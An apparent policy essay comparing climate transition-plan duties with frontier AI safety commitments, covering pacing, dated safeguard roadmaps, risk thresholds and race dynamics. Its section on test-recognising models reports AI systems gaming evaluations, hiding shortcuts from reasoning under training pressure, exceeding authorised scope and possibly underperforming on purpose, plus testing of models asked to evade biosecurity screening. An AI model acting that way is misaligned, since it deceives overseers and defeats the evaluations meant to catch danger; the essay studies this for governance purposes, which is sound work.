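Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland expects this to matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept waiting throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't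 independent. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

A more general criticism is that a developer that waits for a threshold slows down too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a model capable of serious harm. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve weak arguments, and developers would then continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

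The August slowdown partly counters the cliff argument, because OpenAI reacted to preliminary evidence. But these episodes don't show that developers will reliably do so. The companies chose when to pause and when to resume, and nobody reading their frameworks in January 2026 could have predicted the dates.

### Adding dates to conditional promises

A developer can commit to a date for having a safeguard ready even if it can't say when a model will become dangerous. In the earlier example, it could commit to finishing half of its planned security work by mid-2027 and the rest by mid-2028, or sooner if a model reaches the threshold. Outsiders could then check its progress in 2027 without knowing when a model will reach the threshold.

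Anthropic has published something similar since February 2026, a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists goals with target dates. In *Previous goals*, Anthropic keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or changed.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new dated goal followed |
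| List what a high-security research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Systematic checks that models and training data match the company's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly completed, then retired |
| Internal system that finds weaknesses in safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |

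The completed goal on finding weaknesses shows how specific a promise about safeguards with a deadline can be. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for getting past its filters against biological weapons. It made 24 comparisons between their best attempts and those of its automated system, covering eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months.

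Anthropic announced a new date for the postponed goal ten days before the original deadline, and explained that it had moved resources to more urgent security work. Its staff had also become sceptical that it could run its research on isolated networks within a year or two. Under an ordinary conditional commitment, readers would have learned none of this, because no threshold had been crossed.

The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, including on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but reported doing less of this than intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. The check may have been useless, but since 19 October the roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, the safeguard most directly concerned with loss of control.

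When a developer publishes dates for its safeguards, outsiders can also compare them with its own forecasts of what its systems will be able to do. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. If the early forecast proves right, its systems could have this ability months before those improvements are in place.

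This record covers one company over eight months, and the company grades itself. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments". It also says it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so California's attorney general probably couldn't penalise it for missing a date on the roadmap. Still, the roadmap shows that a developer can publish dated goals for safeguards without revealing all its security details, since Anthropic removes sensitive ones from the public version.

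Outsiders can't tell from the dates for safeguards how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI has taken a step towards showing this by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It proposes using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a shared limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It hasn't said where that limit should be. Perplexity alone also can't show whether a model can break into a network, much as a furnace's temperature doesn't show its emissions.

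*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a measure much closer to an emissions target. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety work and making models more capable, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a developer starts with 64% going to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year. Outsiders could track a developer's progress towards the cap through each disclosure, and identifying a breach wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model. But more efficient training could get around the cap, as it could with California's compute threshold.

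## Differences between decarbonisation and frontier AI risk that matter for a plan duty

Carbon dioxide has an agreed unit and an agreed global limit, and each tonne does roughly the same damage, but none of this is true of AI risk. Dates and audited compute figures can still make an AI developer's promises nearly as easy to check as an emissions target. How much the differences matter depends on which part of a transition plan a legislature wants to copy.

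### No common unit

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever its source, so a regulator can add up a company's emissions and compare the total with last year's or a competitor's. AI developers' thresholds don't give regulators a common measure like this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow.

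But carbon accounting also depends on agreement. Methane warms the planet much more strongly than carbon dioxide but leaves the atmosphere much sooner, so a tonne of it counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and about 80 over 20 years. The choice of period is a convention, and governments chose 100 years for their official totals. Accountants also had to agree on how to assign emissions to companies. If a company runs a plant that emits 1 Mt a year but owns only 40% of it, it can report 1 Mt or 0.4 Mt, depending on the method. The first carbon markets worked badly too. Christoph recalls that the EU issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, yet emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%.

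Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit for AI misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*) by the chance of success (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). They calculate this for attacks with and without AI assistance, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. The estimate is then adjusted for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to vetted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, the model adds $50 million.

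The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If the success rate with AI were 5% instead of 3%, the unrestricted model would add $550 million. Even the harm from cybercrime without AI is uncertain. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, whereas Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other inputs themselves for illustration, and they found too little evidence to support any figure for biological weapons.

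*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine more detailed models of cyber risk. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The report compares this work to nuclear power's gradual move from verbal to numerical risk assessment. But the estimates depend on benchmarks, which AI developers quickly outgrow. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so that benchmark can't distinguish it from a more dangerous successor.

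The argument from the history of carbon accounting is therefore only partly convincing. Those disputes were over how to convert between gases and allocate emissions that instruments could detect, whereas there are hardly any past events against which to check estimates of catastrophic AI risk. A plan duty could still require developers to publish estimates in a common format, with their inputs and ranges. Penalising a developer for exceeding a limit on total estimated risk would be a mistake, because the developer could usually get below the limit by changing an assumption.

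### No agreed limit

Governments agreed on a temperature limit, from which scientists can calculate a carbon budget and a decarbonisation pathway. No government has set a comparable limit for AI. The Seoul commitments of 2024 left that decision to companies, which promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The laws in California and New York define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely a developer may let one become.

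Most developers haven't set a tolerable level of risk either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance because it refers to "acceptable" risk without defining it. That framework's wording matches Google DeepMind's.

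Many developers instead judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they use different baselines. If the baseline is the risk from what is already on the market, it rises with every release. Ten models that each add 2% to the existing risk would together raise it by about 22%, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

The best reply is that the climate limit is also a political decision, and governments took a long time to reach it. They agreed to deal with the problem at Rio in 1992, adopted binding cuts for industrialised countries at Kyoto in 1997, and set temperature limits in the Paris Agreement in 2015. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* recommends the history of Rio and Kyoto to the organisers of AI summits. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* takes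 the climate treaties as evidence that states can reach binding agreements on contentious subjects, though they have no comprehensive one on AI.

Two papers propose ways to choose a limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing the likelihood of each outcome with its severity, adding a safety margin for errors in the estimates, and including groups besides the developers in the decision. For automated AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold based on how much a model speeds up AI progress compared with the previous trend, which avoids having to decide how much harm is tolerable. That gives companies a common trigger, but someone must still decide what safeguards it requires.

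Even if governments agreed on a limit for AI risk, developers would have to meet it from the start. Suppose governments required the chance of an AI catastrophe to stay below one in 1,000 a year and divided this equally among five developers. Each would have to stay below one in 5,000 every year, including the first, whereas a steelmaker can start well above its final emissions target and approach it over 25 years. A plan duty for AI therefore needs conditions that a developer must meet before it trains or releases a model. Gradually tightening targets only make sense for preparing safeguards.

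### One failure can undo the rest

A steelmaker that planned to cut emissions by 4 Mt and cut them by 3.6 Mt has delivered about 90% of the climate benefit. An AI developer that has finished nine of ten planned measures to protect its model weights is also 90% on track by its own count, but it may have prevented nothing. If the tenth measure was to close off an old server, thieves who find that server can still take the whole model.

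Climate change can also bring sudden disasters, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate damage has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but far too likely to ignore, and *Resources* applies his argument to AI. This is a good reason to take both risks seriously, but a steelmaker's position still differs from an AI developer's. The chance of an ice sheet collapsing depends on the world's total emissions, so each company's cuts reduce it a little, but a severe AI accident could come from one company's model, however careful the others were.

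Partial progress can greatly reduce risk when safeguards come in layers. An attacker who has to succeed at three steps, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the developer cuts one of those chances to 5%, the total falls to 1.25%. Partial progress helps less when the attacker has alternative routes. If an attacker can enter a network through a fraudulent email or a software flaw, and each works half the time, the chance of getting in is 75%. Blocking every fraudulent email only reduces it to 50%.

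SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of layered safeguards. The biosecurity group asked an early version of OpenAI's model for help evading the screening meant to stop people ordering dangerous genetic material. The model rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were off, but always refused with the full safeguards on. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

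An AI plan can't be assessed by counting completed measures. A developer should have to show which measures back each other up and which are the only protection against a particular route to harm, and to finish those sole protections before the dangerous model exists.

### Models that can recognise a test

Language models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, whereas a furnace emits the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests.

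A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently during one. The same paper cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work finding that such remarks often accompany safer behaviour, and that artificially changing a model's awareness of a test changes its behaviour, in different directions for different models. An outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

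The newest models make the results harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

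An informal experiment suggests that some of the improvement at Anthropic may not carry over to real work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was measuring its behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, made almost no difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a programming benchmark that wasn't designed as a trap. The work took a couple of days and covered very few tasks, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

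Rewarding a good result on a measure can make that measure less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer terms associated with shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

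If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 1,000 at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, would become 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. A regulator who tracked only what the model wrote would see a large improvement while the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. This was a small run that Google didn't use for any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect a similar effect. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty, and a model can lower it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

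A plan duty could unintentionally create the same pressure. Suppose a developer promises to get its model's misbehaviour score below 1% by June, and faces a fine if it misses the target. Its engineers might train several versions and keep the one with the lowest score. Some versions will score low because they behave well, and others because they recognise the test. The more versions the engineers try, the more likely they are to find one that recognises the test.

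Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions only then, and the EU responded by adding road tests. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, but their developers may not know this is happening, whereas investigators could find Volkswagen's software and the engineers who wrote it. A plan duty should still follow the EU's example by requiring developers to monitor models in real use. It should also require them to report, alongside test scores, any signs that a model recognised it was being tested, and it should not attach a fine or a bonus to any single score.

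Models could also do badly on tests on purpose. Most conditional commitments depend on a test to show that a model has become dangerous, so a model that hid an ability would not trigger the safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a plan duty could require other developers to do the same.

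### Yearly plans and models that change within months

Article 22 required yearly updates and targets up to 2050. That suited steelmakers, whose furnaces last for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it as its flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after finding that it met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer that updated its plan every January could have released both models between updates.

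The obvious solution is to require a plan update whenever a developer trains or releases a much more capable model. Outside testers can work fast enough for this. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It began testing the revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. However, SecureBio tested only for biological risks, and a problem that took months to fix would have forced OpenAI to delay the release or go ahead with weaker safeguards.

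Some parts of a developer's plan do change slowly. Secure data centres take a long time to build, and a company can't hire and train a large security team in a few weeks. Yearly milestones over two or three years still make sense for these parts. A 2050 target would be pointless, since nobody can say what a developer will be building by then.

### What publication gives away

Publishing the details of an AI safeguard can weaken it. A steelmaker that publishes its transition plan may help a competitor, but it doesn't make its furnaces more dangerous. If SecureBio had announced in October that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a certain kind of request, people with access to that version would have known what to ask. It published its summary on 2 December, after OpenAI had fixed the problem. Security researchers usually also wait for a fix before they publish the details of a software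 flaw.

Tests can also lose their value once they are public, because the questions may end up in the training data for later models. Some research suggests that models that learned about evaluations during training behave more safely in them, even when they never mention being tested. But Anterola and colleagues observe that when companies rely on their own private tests, outsiders find it hard to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

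The need for secrecy is a reason to split the plan into public and confidential parts, much as EU law already requires full reports to go to the AI Office. Developers could publish their thresholds, deadlines and overall results, give a regulator the weaknesses and test questions, and publish some of the details of a flaw once they have fixed it. The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what stays secret, because a company with bad safeguards could hide them by claiming that publication would help attackers. A regulator that has read the full version can tell whether that claim is justified.

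### A handful of developers

The small number of companies is the one difference that clearly favours a plan duty for AI. Under Article 22, an authority with 200 inspectors would have had about 35 companies per inspector. The same authority would have at least 25 inspectors for each of the five to eight large developers in California.

That makes it practical to supervise a whole company, much as bank supervisors do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A rule for the company also covers research models it never sells. This matters because OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face break-in during a test rather than while a customer was using them.

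Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI complied but wanted more clarity on how future approvals would work. Even if a government can examine every release, without a plan officials have no agreed standard to apply and the developer can't prepare, which is roughly what OpenAI complained about.

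Close supervision would make the authority depend on a few companies for its information, and probably for many of its recruits. It would also have only a few plans to compare. An official who reads 200 cement companies' plans soon learns what a serious one looks like, but five AI developers could all overlook the same risk, and comparing their plans might not reveal it.

### Which differences defeat the analogy

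A law can't give AI developers a falling curve of permitted risk and check their position on it each year. There is currently no unit for measuring the risk and no agreed limit for the curve to reach. Both gaps could close, since governments once had no temperature limit either. A more lasting obstacle is that a developer close to its target can still cause the whole disaster. The analogy therefore fails for the path to a distant target, which is the part of a transition plan that most people think of first.

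It also fails for any duty to achieve a particular test score, at least until researchers can rule out that a model is responding to the test. But Article 22 required companies to decide on actions, fund them, name who was responsible and carry them out. A developer can do all of that without knowing its exact level of risk, and an inspector can check whether it did. Speed, secrecy and the small number of developers affect only how often the plan must change, who may read it and how closely someone can supervise it.

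## Competition, leakage and the case for a common rule

Customers of the companies a government supervises can switch to companies it doesn't. A steelmaker that closes a blast furnace may lose sales to one that keeps burning coal, and an AI developer that holds back a model may lose users to one that doesn't. Opponents of plan duties conclude that a country shouldn't restrain its own companies, while supporters conclude that the law should bind every company at once. The strength of each argument depends on how much of the harm moves elsewhere.

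### How much carbon leaks

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home, so at a rate of 100% global emissions do not fall. If European steelmakers cut emissions by 10 Mt and foreign steelmakers emit 2 Mt more as a result, the rate is 20% and global emissions fall by 8 Mt.

Emissions can move in several ways. Customers may buy foreign steel, or a European company may build its next plant abroad. If Europe burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries may burn more. Leakage can also be negative, because a cleaner furnace developed under a strict policy may spread to countries without such a policy.

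*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies. In the 25 that gave comparable forecasts from economic models, leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Estimates were almost 5 percentage points lower for each extra 10% of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. In one model, leakage through competition fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort.

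Studies of actual outcomes have found much less leakage through trade. Chen and colleagues pooled the results of three of these studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. Colmer and colleagues studied French manufacturers and found that companies covered by the EU carbon market cut emissions by 14–16% with no detectable loss of output or jobs, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

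The evidence that investment moves is stronger. Companies covered by the EU carbon market and by China's regional pilot schemes shifted some investment to places without a carbon price. In China, this happened when carbon cost only about $5 a tonne. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D’Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025), a study of how the carbon price affects where companies build capacity, found leakage mainly in polluting industries and a small effect overall.

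The forecasts and the later studies differ partly because the EU gave its most exposed factories many of their emission allowances for free. Most of the trade studies cover the years when it did so, so they can't show what would happen if factories paid for all their allowances. They also compare companies or trade flows, so they miss leakage through world energy prices. Models can include energy prices, but many assume that capital can't move between countries, so they miss leakage through investment abroad, which the later studies found most clearly.

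More recent data suggest that the early results were too reassuring. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, found that as the policy tightened in the 2010s, the share of carbon-intensive inputs that French companies bought from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points. The theory predicts this shift, although the figure is not a leakage rate.

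Leakage also seems to be higher where a product crosses borders easily. It was 45% in one model of California's carbon market, because power companies could import electricity from neighbouring states. Access to an AI model crosses borders even more easily than electricity.

### Free allowances and the border charge

Suppose a European steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and an allowance costs €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Without free allowances, it pays €150 per tonne of steel, while a foreign competitor may pay nothing. If the EU gives it free allowances for 1.5 of those 2 tonnes, it pays €37.50. It still has a reason to cut emissions, since it can sell any allowance it doesn't use. But the price of its steel includes little of the carbon cost, so customers have less reason to use steel sparingly or switch to another material.

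The European Commission's current list of industries at risk of leakage runs to 2030. Governments may compensate factories for higher electricity prices, but they should limit this aid to 25% of their carbon market revenue.

The EU is gradually replacing free allowances with a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, on imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026, but the EU delayed the sale of the certificates that pay for it by a year, to 2027, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Green Deal Simplification Tracker*. The charge is reduced to reflect the free allowances that European factories still receive. In the example, an importer of equally dirty steel would pay €37.50 per tonne at first and €150 once free allowances end.

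In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, a border charge lowers leakage by about 8 percentage points, but some leakage remains. The charge doesn't stop other countries from burning the coal that Europe no longer wants, and a foreign steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Large companies want further relief, and the European Round Table for Industry asks the EU to lower its cap on emissions more slowly (ERT, 2026).

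Transition plan requirements have no direct equivalent of the carbon border charge. Customs officials can charge for two tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they can't calculate how much to charge per tonne of steel when the producer has no transition plan.

### The level playing field in Article 22

In a February 2025 letter, a group of legal academics defended Article 22 as a way to create a level playing field, arguing that without a common rule, courts in each member state would set different requirements (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Concerns regarding potential re-opening of Article 22 CSDDD*, 2025). Nestlé, Unilever and the lighting company Signify also appealed to a level playing field when they opposed weakening the EU's sustainability rules. Companies that have already spent money preparing for a rule have an interest in seeing it applied to their competitors.

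The academics were mainly concerned with differences between EU countries. The opposing argument is about competition with non-EU companies, which Article 22 addressed only in part, by covering foreign companies with large EU sales. An Indian steelmaker with €100 million of EU sales would not have needed a plan, so a European company competing with it in India would have borne a cost that its rival avoided.

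The cost of the paperwork was probably too small to matter much. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, that put the cost of complying with the whole due diligence directive at 0.13% of companies' 2023 payouts to shareholders. The competitive disadvantage would have come mainly from carrying out the plans, and would have been largest for companies with demanding plans.

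Covering foreign companies also creates opponents abroad. A US senator introduced the PROTECT USA Act to shield American companies from the EU directive.

Article 22 would not have equalised costs even among the companies it covered. Each company would have set its own targets and judged what its best efforts allowed, so a cautious steelmaker could have promised much less than its competitor while both complied. A common duty to have a plan equalises costs only to the extent that the law also controls what the plans contain.

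### Two developers deciding how long to test

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. They acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Suppose two developers compete for $100 billion of profit. If both test their models for the same length of time, each gets half. If only one cuts its testing, it reaches customers sooner and gets $70 billion, leaving $30 billion for the other. Each developer that cuts its testing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole industry. The table gives the first developer's expected profit.

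| | Competitor tests fully | Competitor cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | $50 billion | $27 billion |
| Developer cuts testing | $63 billion | $40 billion |

Cutting back on testing is more profitable whatever the competitor does, so both developers cut and each expects $40 billion. Both would prefer a law that made them test fully, because each would then expect $50 billion. In this example, cutting is more profitable as long as each developer that cuts adds less than about 29 percentage points to the risk. The table also leaves out the harm to everyone else, and that harm is the main reason to want a law.

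A law that only required each developer to write and follow a testing plan wouldn't change the table, because either developer could plan a short test. To change it, the law would have to set a minimum test length for both.

Developers might agree on a minimum standard without a law, but Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Other critics fear that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. A minimum standard with high fixed costs could have that effect, which is one argument for applying it only to the largest developers.

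Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. In his November essay, he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This resembles negative carbon leakage, in which a cleaner technology spreads. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, and the effect is most plausible for cheap practices. A competitor can copy a new test to attract staff, but copying a six-month delay would cost it much more.

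### What models of the race can show

In practice, developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high they slow down even without a law, because each has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or slowing down can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

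Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a cheater can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Disclosure is therefore useful even in a law without a minimum standard. If developers had to report promptly on models they use internally, each could slow down with less fear that its competitors were secretly racing. Reports that went only to a regulator would help less, unless the regulator told competitors enough to reassure them.

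*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule might achieve. The model has three developers and covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one developer follows the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

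Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would spend half their compute on capabilities research. Because these are assumptions, the model can't show that a race would be this fast or this dangerous, only that, if it is, voluntary restraint by one developer is a poor substitute for a rule that binds all three.

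The result also depends on researchers learning how to make AI safer during the delay. If they learned nothing, slowing down would add risk, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models the race, acknowledges that it treats the speed of safety learning as given, although companies can choose how much to invest in it.

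Gan applies the model to the White House Accord. The accord's audits might reduce risk by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence of how people behave under such incentives. Participants in its race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Such games are designed to reward unsafe development. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company facing a safe opponent earns 2.4 points a round for developing unsafely and 1 point for developing safely. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to an incentive, but it doesn't test whether AI companies face one of that size.

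### How close the followers are

A national rule is worth less if foreign developers are close behind. California's law covers perhaps five to eight large developers, and Gan's scenario has only three at the frontier. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

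Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Other measures give different answers. According to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. The gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Of 35 benchmarks published by the Chinese company Moonshot, its Kimi K3 model beat Anthropic's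 Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

A gap of a few months can still be useful. If only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, and their developers keep criminals from using them for it, defenders have about half a year to fix such flaws before an open-weight model can find them. After that, criminals can use the open model, where the closed developers' safeguards don't apply. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

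### When the leader slows, followers may slow too

Slowing the leading AI developers would also slow their followers, who learn from them, whereas a European steelmaker that cuts production doesn't make foreign furnaces less productive. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer because Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from and fewer new methods to copy or steal.

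Followers clearly copy the leading AI companies. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts. Companies can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a company reach a given level of ability with several times less compute.

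But copying explains only part of what followers achieve. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Followers also have to do much of the trial-and-error training themselves, and they spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they do a lot of their own research. They would still make progress if the leader stopped, but more slowly.

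The benefit also depends on what the leader delays. If it trains a stronger model but doesn't sell access to it, competitors can't distil the model, though they might still steal it. A leader with weak security could therefore even lengthen its lead by pausing to improve security. But if Anthropic pauses while OpenAI continues, Chinese companies can copy OpenAI's models instead. This supports a rule for all the leading developers more than it supports restraint by one.

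### Whether market access reaches foreign developers

The EU can make access to its market depend on complying with its AI Act, much as Article 22 would have done for transition plans. This works well against companies with many European customers, but less well against a company that earns little in Europe and publishes its model's weights. Customs officials can stop a shipment of steel, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after a regulator bans it. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million would also exempt smaller foreign developers, however capable their models.

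Setting conditions on market access gives a government even less control over training. A Chinese developer could comply with all of Europe's rules on the models it sells there and still train a more dangerous one for use in China.

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, which implies a limit on how long they can slow down. How strict that limit is depends partly on whether China is trying to win the same race. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry as more focused on efficiency, wide adoption and uses such as robotics than on building the most capable model. If so, an American delay carries less risk than it would if both countries were racing for the same goal, though DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building artificial general intelligence.

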